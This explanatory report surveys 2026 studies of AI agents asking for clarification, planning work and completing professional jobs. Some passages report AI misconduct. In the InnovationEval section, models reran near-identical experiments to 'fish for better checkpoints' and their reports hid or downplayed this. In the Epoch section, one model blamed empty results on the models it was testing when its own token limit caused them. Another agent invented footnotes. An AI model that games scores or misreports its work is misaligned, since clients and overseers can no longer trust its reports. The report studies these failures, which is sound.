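| Version of the task | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – | – |
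| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Even when the request contained no goal, agents asked for one in fewer than a third of runs (middle column). Needless questions were less of a problem, since at most 16 per cent of the runs with a question, in any version, succeeded without an answer.

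The success rates need more caution because the graders always used the complete version. An agent that answered the request for "a suitable summary" with a sensible paragraph would fail, because the right answer was a line count. The zero in the last row is close to meaningless, since agents failed for breaking a rule they had never been given. The researchers had removed a ban on certain restricted files from those versions, and the request in their published example even invites the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". The result is still a fair warning to clients not to expect an agent to guess what is off limits.

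Agents that write research reports seem no better at noticing what a request leaves out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed the scope, the technical terms and the stated preferences from questions in three benchmarks, then gave the vaguer questions to three such agents. On one benchmark, the quality scores fell by at least 60 per cent. The agents showed no sign of noticing the missing details in 74 to 93 per cent of these reports, and only GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification more than about 1 per cent of the time.

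A reader would have trouble spotting the failure, because the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before. One full question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the agent wrote a respectable answer, but it was mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

In three of the four types of deletion, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice the larger gaps, which are also harder to guess. This seems more likely than that stating the assumption made the reports worse. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the client can correct it.

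### The model, the harness and the prompt

These rates depend heavily on the set-up as well as on the model. On the office tasks, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87 per cent of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79 and Gemini 3 Flash in 32. When Gulati and colleagues ran the same three models on a selection of tasks from the same source, the rates were 52, 23 and 0 per cent. The models ranked in the same order in both studies, so some of the difference between them is real.

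A sentence in the prompt can change the level a lot. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in one version that the user was waiting to answer questions, and in another that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 attempts each, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Asking fewer than half as many questions reduced its gain from asking by only about a third. In effect, the prompt raised c, and the model mostly dropped the questions that mattered less, as it should under the rule.

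Prompting GPT-5.2 to write an explicit plan first apparently made it find more to ask about, without making it much better at telling which gaps mattered. On the office tasks with the most damaging gaps, it asked in 77 per cent of attempts with the prompt and 74 per cent without it. On the tasks where the gap did no harm, the prompt raised its rate from 58 to 88 per cent.

The harness also affects how often agents ask, though less uniformly. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 27 per cent of runs with vague instructions, compared with 9 to 11 per cent in the other three. With NullClaw excluded, the rates varied more between models than between harnesses. NullClaw's effect also depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47 per cent of runs in NullClaw and 3 per cent in another harness, OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked about half as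 often in NullClaw as in OpenClaw. Anyone claiming that "AI doesn't ask" therefore needs to specify the model, the software and the instructions.

### What the client never thought of

All these experiments share a weakness that more careful scoring can't fix. The researchers made each task vague by deleting part of a complete version, which tends to leave a noticeable gap. One office task told the agent to make sure that all cell values were horizontally centred in their cells. After the deletion, it read "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which clearly doesn't make sense as an instruction. But the question "How long must the plates cool?" reads as complete, with nothing to hint that the plates might be in a stack.

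*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. A foreman who has stacked plates for twenty years doesn't mention that they are stacked, and may not know that stacking affects the answer. The ask-or-assume rule doesn't help here, because an agent can estimate p only for an assumption it knows it is making. To think of asking about stacking, the agent needs to know how plates cool and how people work in workshops.

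Testing with a simulated user can even penalise this kind of insight. In the online-tool tasks, Pu and colleagues instructed the simulated user to answer any question that went beyond the original task description by saying that it wasn't sure or couldn't remember. If the description's author had never thought about stacking, an agent that asked about it would get one of those answers, and the question would be counted as wasted. The rewards in *Asking What Matters* have the same flaw, since a question counts as answerable only if the full bug report contains the answer. A model trained that way learns to recover what a client had in mind, but it might also learn to avoid questions about things the client hadn't considered.

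Deleting details from a request can also make a test too hard. In the same spreadsheet task, the header cells were supposed to be sky blue, with the exact colour code #87CEEB. No agent could guess the code once it was deleted, but most real clients who forgot to name a shade would accept any decent blue. The measured losses may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary vagueness, even though the tests make the gaps easier to find.

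Wen and colleagues came closest to studying real vague requests. They had three junior researchers use a research agent for their own work over two weeks and rewrite any question that got a disappointing answer. In 176 cases the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The scope was missing from 45 per cent of the first attempts, the right technical term from 37 per cent and a preference about the answer from 33 per cent. The researchers presumably hadn't known they needed some of these details until they saw the wrong report. But the benchmark questions in the main experiment were again complete questions with pieces removed, and the researchers' rewrites include only the gaps they eventually noticed.

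## Can AI systems plan specialised work as well as carry it out?

An agent that has asked all the right questions about the steel plates still has to use the answers to choose the steps, put them in order and decide where to check them. Engineers have built systems that plan work in several ways, and by late 2026 researchers had begun to test the planning separately from the work.

### Plans that change during the work

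A single agent usually works in a loop. It writes a list of steps, carries out the first one, reads the result and changes the rest of the list if it needs to. On the plate job, it might plan to use the one-temperature formula, learn that the plates cool in oil, get a Biot number of 0.44 and switch to the slab equation. The loop only works if the agent looks at the right evidence. If calculating the Biot number isn't on the list, the formula still produces a plausible time, and the agent has no reason to revise the plan.

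In another arrangement, a coordinating agent writes the plan and gives each part to a different agent, as in Anthropic's harness for long programming jobs. Each agent then has less to read and only one part to work on. But a coordinator can leave things out of its instructions, just as a client can. If it passes on "h = 25" without saying that the number was a guess, the agent that writes the final instruction will have no reason to tell somebody to put a thermometer on a plate to check it.

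More agents don't necessarily produce better plans. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six leading models, working alone or in teams, propose experiments to follow up recent papers on language processing. The teams cost more, and their proposals were not clearly better overall.

### Searching for a workflow

A program can also search for a good workflow before the work begins. An early example was the system in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu and colleagues, 2024), which represented workflows as code and kept a list of past attempts to learn from. According to *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), this system struggled to find effective workflows in a limited number of rounds because a plain list was too crude a record. The AFlow system instead keeps a tree in which each branch is a change to an earlier workflow.

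A workflow in AFlow is a short program. Each step sends a prompt to a language model, and the code between the steps determines what happens next, including any conditions and loops. For a maths problem, the program might ask for several answers, combine them, have the model review the result and revise it if the review finds a fault. The model and its settings stay the same throughout, so the search can change only the prompts and the code. Zhang and colleagues also supply ready-made building blocks, called operators, for common routines such as reviewing and revising. The search then runs as follows:

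1. Split a set of problems with known answers, using a fifth for the search and keeping the rest for a final test. Run an almost empty workflow five times on the search problems, and keep the ones where its score varies most.
2. Pick an existing workflow to improve. Four fifths of the probability favours workflows with high scores, and the other fifth is spread evenly. The empty workflow always stays in the running, so the search can start afresh if it gets stuck.
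3. Have a language model propose a variant. It sees the chosen workflow, the earlier changes to it, whether each one helped, and a log of the answers alongside the correct ones.
4. Run the variant several times on the search problems and score it.
5. Record the result. If the variant has the best score so far, it becomes the new leader. Otherwise its failure stays on record, so that the model can avoid repeating it. Go back to step 2 until the rounds run out or the search stops making progress.

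In symbols, AFlow looks for

W* = arg max G(W, T)

where T is the task, W is a workflow and G is the function that scores it. On six benchmarks of programming, maths and questions about texts, the workflows it found scored 5.7 per cent higher on average than ones designed by people, and 19.5 per cent higher than those from earlier automatic methods. On some tasks, they let smaller models outperform GPT-4o, then a leading model, at less than a twentieth of the cost.

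*A²Flow* (2025), a later system, also automates the choice of operators. A language model writes operators for particular cases using expert examples, groups the similar ones and refines each group into a general version. The system performed 2.4 per cent better than the leading alternatives on general tasks and 19.3 per cent better on tasks where an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment, and it used 37 per cent fewer resources. Experts contribute less than before but still provide the examples.

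Somebody also has to provide G, and the search will only be as good as that score. To use AFlow for its cooling jobs, the workshop would need a file of past jobs with the right answers. If those answers came from the textbook formula instead of measurements, the thermometer step, which is the workflow's most useful check, would take time without ever raising the score, so the search would produce an efficient workflow that left it out.

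Random variation can also make a workflow look better than it is. Suppose a search tries 20 equally good workflows, each of which solves 70 per cent of problems in the long run. If it tests each one on 100 problems, the best will probably appear to solve about 79 per cent by luck. The more workflows the search tries, the larger this overestimate is likely to be. Repeated runs reduce the error, and a final test on problems the search never used will expose it. AFlow keeps most of its problems back for this reason.

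Zhang and colleagues studied only reasoning tasks that a program can score numerically. AFlow and its successors show that a machine can design workflows for such tasks, and that these can be better than human designs. But a specialist who gets a new kind of request has no set of solved examples and no scoring function, and must also work out what a good result would look like.

### What the checks are worth

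Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The chance that the whole job succeeds is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the agent checks every step, catches four of every five errors and repairs the ones it catches. Only 1 per cent of the steps still go wrong, so the chance of success is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Without the checks, the agent would have to make a fifth as many errors to do this well.

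Where the checks go also matters. Suppose the agent checks only the final result, with the same four-in-five chance of noticing a failure, and starts over whenever it notices one. It will end with a good result 74 per cent of the time, but will do about twice as much work on average. An agent that checks each step as it goes has to repeat only the step that failed.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors tend to cluster in hard jobs. If half of all jobs are easy (99 per cent reliability per step) and half are hard (91 per cent), the average per step is still 95 per cent, but the share of jobs that succeed without any checks rises from 36 to 48 per cent.

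The checks depend on a similar assumption, which is less likely to hold. An agent that wrongly believes the one-temperature formula works in oil will probably still believe it when it reviews its own calculation. If shared mistakes like this mean the checks catch only two errors in five, the chance of success falls from 82 per cent to 54 per cent. A thermometer is a better check because it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about heat. The agent also has to act on what it finds. In Yang and Wang's tests, some models pointed out a flaw in a problem and still marked it "solved".

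### Dividing a long project

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the argument that very long projects should be out of reach for AI because every extra step adds a chance of failure. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and often describes a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it.

She points out that short tasks are hard to divide. Nobody could usefully share out an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the ones before it. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, splits into parts that keep affecting one another. A month's work divides much better, and people may even benefit from writing down how the pieces fit together. Projects that take years of labour nearly always consist of smaller pieces, so she suggests that many big software projects might be collections of tasks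 that each take a few weeks.

If that is right, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on a project of any size. Manager AIs would divide the work among worker AIs. With good records, no single agent would need to understand the whole project.

A lot depends on "consistently". Six months of full-time work is about 13 tasks of 80 hours each. If agents have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each task, they have a 51 per cent chance of completing all 13. At a 50 per cent success rate, the one used in METR's best-known measure, that chance falls to about 1 in 8,000. A manager that recognised failed tasks and sent them back would do far better, so the scheme needs good checks as well as a good division of the work.

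Cotra herself thinks that dividing a long project into small pieces probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit a great deal from an intuitive sense of the bigger picture, which the tickets that software teams use to track tasks don't fully capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without this sense to carry it out might take two months, or about 350 hours of work. That is more than four times as long as any of the pieces would take. Writing the plan would then be the hardest task in the project, and an agent that could manage only 80-hour tasks couldn't do it. Simon had a similar worry about an architect who divides a house into small problems and neglects the connections between them.

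She still thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because AI agents cost so little and work so persistently that they could keep far more records than human teams do. That seems plausible for software, where most of the work already exists as text. It would be harder in a workshop where the reasons for some practices have never been written down, such as why the night shift hangs plates on the left-hand rail.

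### Choosing the next experiment

To measure planning, researchers have to separate it from execution, because a good plan can give poor results if it is carried out badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for machine learning research. The model under test acts as a "Researcher". It studies the problem, describes an experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to try next, but it can't write or run experiment code. A "Coder", which is always Claude Opus 4.8, does that. The two continue until they have used 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or until 120 hours have passed.

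There are eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data, adapting existing models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, to play the Researcher with the same Coder and the same limits. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. (With 24 experts and eight tasks, the standard is roughly the best of three people, not the best of 24.)

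The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score / computing the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

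This is strong evidence that a model can plan, at least in this setting. Opus 5.5 had to choose its own experiments and use the results to choose the next ones, and it did so more efficiently than professionals. Abram's complaint that language models "don't choose" is hard to maintain here, unless he means only that they lack the authority to.

Separating the roles doesn't seem to have distorted the result much. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did the whole job alone and 0.84 when it planned for a separate Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. The single agent cost about half as much.

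Recent progress has mostly been in speed. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months and shows no sign of accelerating.

The models also had weaknesses that an experienced researcher would notice. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result would hold. It also seldom abandoned an idea halfway, and it tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

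Some of this may improve if a model thinks for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of going idle. Before each experiment, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early. It also searched the literature much more widely. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

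Good predictions also save work, because nobody needs to run an experiment whose result they already know. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. The simplest method is to assume that the next score will equal the last one. The best models have closed about half the gap between that method's accuracy and the highest accuracy that random variation would allow.

None of the winning plans contained a fundamentally new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, modified a part or invented one. It found no inventions among them or among about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe, 72 per cent combined known parts and 8 per cent modified a part. A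 task limited to forty hours on one chip may simply favour sensible combinations of existing methods, as many ordinary engineering jobs do.

### When the goal has no score

In every task of the main TasteVal experiment, the Researcher could submit its work and get a reliable score, usually within ten minutes. Few clients provide anything like that, so Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four tasks in which the model had no access to the scoring function. They told it that somebody would score its work but not exactly how.

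Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had the score available and might have slowed down too without it.

In almost every run, the models built their own test to make up for the missing score. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Both models added the right step to the workflow, but the newer one seems to have designed it better.

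METR tested planning more directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which its researchers then judged. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), which summarises the magazine's coverage, METR considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the same summary quotes METR as rating some newer models, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

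These two verdicts are compatible if a design can be competent without being useful to METR's researchers. By either verdict, the models did worse here than on TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 beat the experts, but they had improved within a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that depends on judgement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

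METR is careful about this distinction in its other reports. METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because Mythos performed strongly on a test of how fast it could make a small language model train.

TasteVal also lets a model correct a poor first choice after ten minutes. Kanke's experiment tested whether models can tell in advance which choice is best. Each model read a recent paper, proposed small experiments, predicted which would succeed and ranked them. A separate program then attempted all 415 proposals, regardless of rank, and three AI models judged the outcomes. They considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

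The models were less impressive at ranking experiments than at proposing them. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valued one more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first. As far as Kanke could measure, the models' predictions were also no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the registered plans. The judges were AI models too, so the counts of worthwhile experiments warrant some caution.

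For the workshop, this is roughly the difference between listing ten sensible ways to shorten the cooling time and knowing which to try first. A good list is nearly enough when each trial takes an afternoon, but the workshop needs to know which option to try first when each trial requires a new furnace.

### Inventing a method

In InnovationEval, the hardest of these tests, AI agents had to develop a new training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, based the test on a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the paper that introduced this technique and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the TasteVal budget. *Can AI automate AI R&D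 yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after adjustment for this. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models' reports made their work look better than it was. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. The same luck inflates the winning score in a search over workflows, but here the models' working notes acknowledged the effect. Fable 5's notes described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model). Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's report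 did not mention them. Both reports also made the methods sound more original than they were.

A client couldn't rely on such a report without repeating much of the checking. When each step in a workflow builds on an earlier result, one inflated score could waste all the work that follows.

Besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble making a known method work. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while the test was under way, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the published result, even though Epoch gave it the full text of the paper. Naming a method in a plan evidently leaves out much of what makes the method work.

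The test covers one invention in one field, and that invention is hard to match. Researchers try many methods that fail, and mostly publish the ones that work. A competent human team with 3,000 hours of chip time would probably also fail to find something as good. The test therefore supports the claim that these models could not yet replace the best human researchers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could plan an ordinary researcher's work. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

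### Fast feedback and familiar parts

InnovationEval also had a ready-made score, and the agents knew which measurements they had to improve, but they still did badly. Having such a score therefore doesn't explain all these results. Part of the explanation is that InnovationEval required something as good as a new method, which is much rarer for anyone to produce than a combination of known methods. On TasteVal, such combinations were good enough to beat the experts, who were mostly combining known methods themselves.

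The quality of the feedback probably matters as well. Fable 5.1 tended not to repeat its experiments, which did limited harm on TasteVal because Jaffe and Sherburn had deliberately chosen tasks with little noise in their scores. On InnovationEval, the scores were noisy enough that a useless method could look successful after a few repeats. An agent without a firm routine for separating real improvements from luck can therefore plan well when scores are reliable but badly when they are noisy. Such a routine is easy to describe, and the best human researchers on TasteVal began with it, so it may also be fairly easy to train or to build into a harness.

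The studies also tested different sets of models. InnovationEval did not include Opus 5.5, the strongest model on TasteVal, so some of the gap may reflect a few months of progress.

This suggests that AI will be good at planning some specialised jobs long before others, even within one trade. The cooling problem is a favourable case because known methods are enough, the goal is a temperature, and the agent can check each trial with a thermometer in 90 minutes. But 40 trials would take 60 hours, so the agent would need to choose them more carefully than a TasteVal model that gets its scores in minutes. If the same workshop wanted a coating to keep the plates from rusting for 15 years, an agent could still draw on known methods, but it would have to rely on accelerated tests and judge how far to trust them.

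## How well do AI systems complete whole jobs in specialised fields?

To complete a whole job, one AI system has to understand the request, plan the work, carry it out and deliver something the client can use. To the client, a failure in planning matters as much as a failure in execution. By late 2026, several organisations had tested AI systems on whole jobs taken from real professional work, and in most of their tests even the best models failed most of the jobs.

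### Doing Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether AI could do the work of Epoch's staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

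In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the requirements in Epoch's task rubrics. The rubrics listed what Epoch expects of an employee, so a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

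One of Astra's failures occurred while it was running a pilot experiment that tested other AI models. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and an experimenter can limit how many tokens a model may use on each question. A model that reaches the limit while it is still reasoning returns no answer. Astra set the limit too low, and 22 per cent of the runs came back empty. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do, although they were caused by the limit it had set.

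Setting the limit too low was an ordinary mistake, and people run pilots partly to catch such mistakes before the main experiment. Astra's larger failure was to attribute the blank results to something else. They made up a fifth of the total, and the obvious next step was to look at a few of them or repeat them with a higher limit. A client who read only the report would have been misled about the models.

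Fable 5.1 failed at abstraction in the more literal sense of leaving out detail. Epoch gave it many examples of the house style and asked for a graphic, and it produced a chart so full of information that readers would struggle to get the point. A designer given the same task left most of that information out. In research design, the models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

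Hong and colleagues also removed one task, making a basic chart, because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the average score down. Restoring this one would add only a few points, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the score could stay flat for years while AI takes over more and more of the work.

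A few weeks later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so strong benchmark results evidently didn't guarantee acceptable work on Epoch's tasks.

### Why 65 per cent of a rubric is not 65 per cent of a job

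Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. They add that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

The value of an unfinished job depends on which part is missing. Suppose a job takes an engineer 8 hours, and an AI system delivers a version that meets 65 per cent of the requirements. Reviewing it takes 2 hours. If the missing 35 per cent takes a proportional share of the work to fix, the engineer spends

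2 + 0.35 × 8 = 4.8 hours

and saves 3.2. But suppose one of the missing items is the choice of method, as it would be if the system had used the one-temperature formula for plates that cool in oil. Everything that depends on that choice is now worthless, so the engineer spends 2 hours finding this out and 8 hours doing the job again. The AI has cost her 2 hours, even though the choice of method may be only one line in the rubric.

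Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, ran into this problem in February 2026 when he tried to get AI to do three of his own tasks. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article on a subject Ho had chosen, using data he supplied. The first draft omitted some of the survey questions it was supposed to discuss and explained one result with unsupported claims. Ho gave about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The revisions fixed some faults but introduced others, and he decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

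For another task, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code had to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The new website worked, but many of its predictions were very different from the real model's. A visitor who didn't know the correct figures could easily have believed the website's predictions.

The remaining task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service, which takes Ho about two tedious hours. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to Substack but left out some of the footnotes and made up the rest. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

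Ho gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of managing each task by the end of 2026, and a 50 per cent chance by dates between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task. He found the article easier to produce than the website but expected AI to take longer to master the article, partly because developers can't easily measure whether writing has improved. The October test used a different set of tasks, so its 65 per cent figure doesn't show how far AI had progressed on these three.

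### Agents' Last Exam

Epoch tested one organisation's work, whereas *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 1,490 tasks in 55 subfields from a classification based on the US government's list of occupations. More than 250 specialists helped to develop the benchmark, mostly by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks to complete. The agent has up to five hours to work on a virtual computer with the relevant professional software. A program then usually compares the agent's files with a reference solution that the agent can't see.

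In the June 2026 results, the best combination was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's own harness, Codex. It completed 24 per cent of the public tasks. The breakdown shows how far apart an average score and a completion rate can be:

| Group of tasks | Number | Average score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach of current agents | 67 | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| One from each subfield | 55 | 36.0% | 22.7% |
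| Hardest | 38 | 11.2% | 0.0% |

On the first group, the average score was almost the same as that of the leaders in Epoch's test. Here the average came from full marks on 38 per cent of the tasks and an average of 43 per cent on the others. A client could use the work that received full marks as delivered, but would first have to identify it.

Four other combinations of model and harness each completed one of the 38 hardest tasks, and the rest completed none.

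The harness again made a large difference. In Codex, the older GPT-5.4 completed only 7.2 per cent of the tasks, so GPT-5.5 seems to have more than tripled the success rate. In the OpenClaw harness, the two models completed 20.5 and 21.1 per cent, so GPT-5.4 could evidently do much of this work already, but not in Codex. Newer models have come out since June, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so these scores probably understate what AI could do by December.

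Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In about three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. Errors in carrying out a sound plan were much less common. Sun and colleagues attributed this to a lack of specialist knowledge. An agent that didn't know how professionals do a job tended to improvise a script instead of opening the software the field uses.

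This supports the claim that AI is worse at deciding how to do a job than at doing it, at least for a model of that generation. It doesn't show that models fail because a field is obscure. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both got some of their best average scores in agriculture and the environment, at around 55 to 85 per cent, and their worst in education, at under 25 per cent.

The test barely measures how AI systems handle vague requests, because specialists had to specify each task's description, input files, software, expected result and grading method. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a bad task, because nobody could check the result objectively. In their improved version, the agent has to reproduce an existing game, so a program can compare the result with the original. The agent no longer has to decide what the game should be like, which was the part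 of the task that required a designer.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI systems on jobs that clients paid for. It has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The fields include architecture, video, audio, data analysis and computer-aided design (CAD). Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of results that pass.

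When the index came out, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or 6 of 240 projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5 (The Decoder gives 16.1 per cent). Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent.

This rise reflects stronger harnesses as well as better models. Each of the newer models had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A separate "critic" agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and sent it back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this loop especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. People designed this part of the workflow, as they did in Anthropic's three-agent harness.

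The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. If Fable 5 had reached its limit every time, 240 projects would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 that passed. Clients paid people an average of $600 per project. Many runs stopped short of the limit, so the real figure was lower, but someone would still have to pick out the one result in six that was acceptable.

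AI can't yet reliably judge how well these jobs have been done. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about the older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 per cent, almost three times the rate from human evaluators, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. It tends to have the same weaknesses as the agents because judging the work means operating the same professional software that they struggle with.

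Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the professionals longer. They still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would have taken a person hours. These results fit Cotra's suggestion that long projects may be easier than they look, although she was writing about software. They are less encouraging for the workshop, because a job that takes an engineer only an afternoon isn't necessarily safe or easy to automate.

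### Engineering and design

In one of the CAD projects, for example, a client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular, and wanted the same ring with a marquise, which is long and pointed at both ends. The client supplied an image containing a reference photo and a table of specifications. The job was to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

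GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all delivered models and pictures. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier AI attempts, but it still failed. The Center for AI Safety considered it unprofessional because the prongs (the small claws that grip the stone) were rounded and showed little effort.

The published summary of the brief doesn't mention prongs. But the points of a marquise chip easily, and jewellers often protect them with V-shaped prongs, which a rectangular stone doesn't need. Whoever makes the model has to realise that the setting must change with the stone. An AI system can follow every instruction in the brief and still miss this.

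Another project required a dimensioned floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, all based on an official property plan, site photos and measurements. GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. A client might have approved the picture and discovered the problem only when a builder asked for the measurements.

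*Agents' Last Exam* has tasks closer to industrial engineering, including 18 workpieces for which an agent has to program a cutting machine. Grading often has two stages. The result must first pass a basic test, such as a check that the cutting tool doesn't collide with anything, or it scores zero. Software then measures the quality of results that pass, for instance how far the finished surface would be from the intended one. An agent's program that would cut a part to within a hundredth of a millimetre but drive the tool into a clamp on the way scores zero, while one that would cut a rougher part safely earns some credit. A machinist would agree with that ranking, but a rubric that only counted the requirements met might not produce it.

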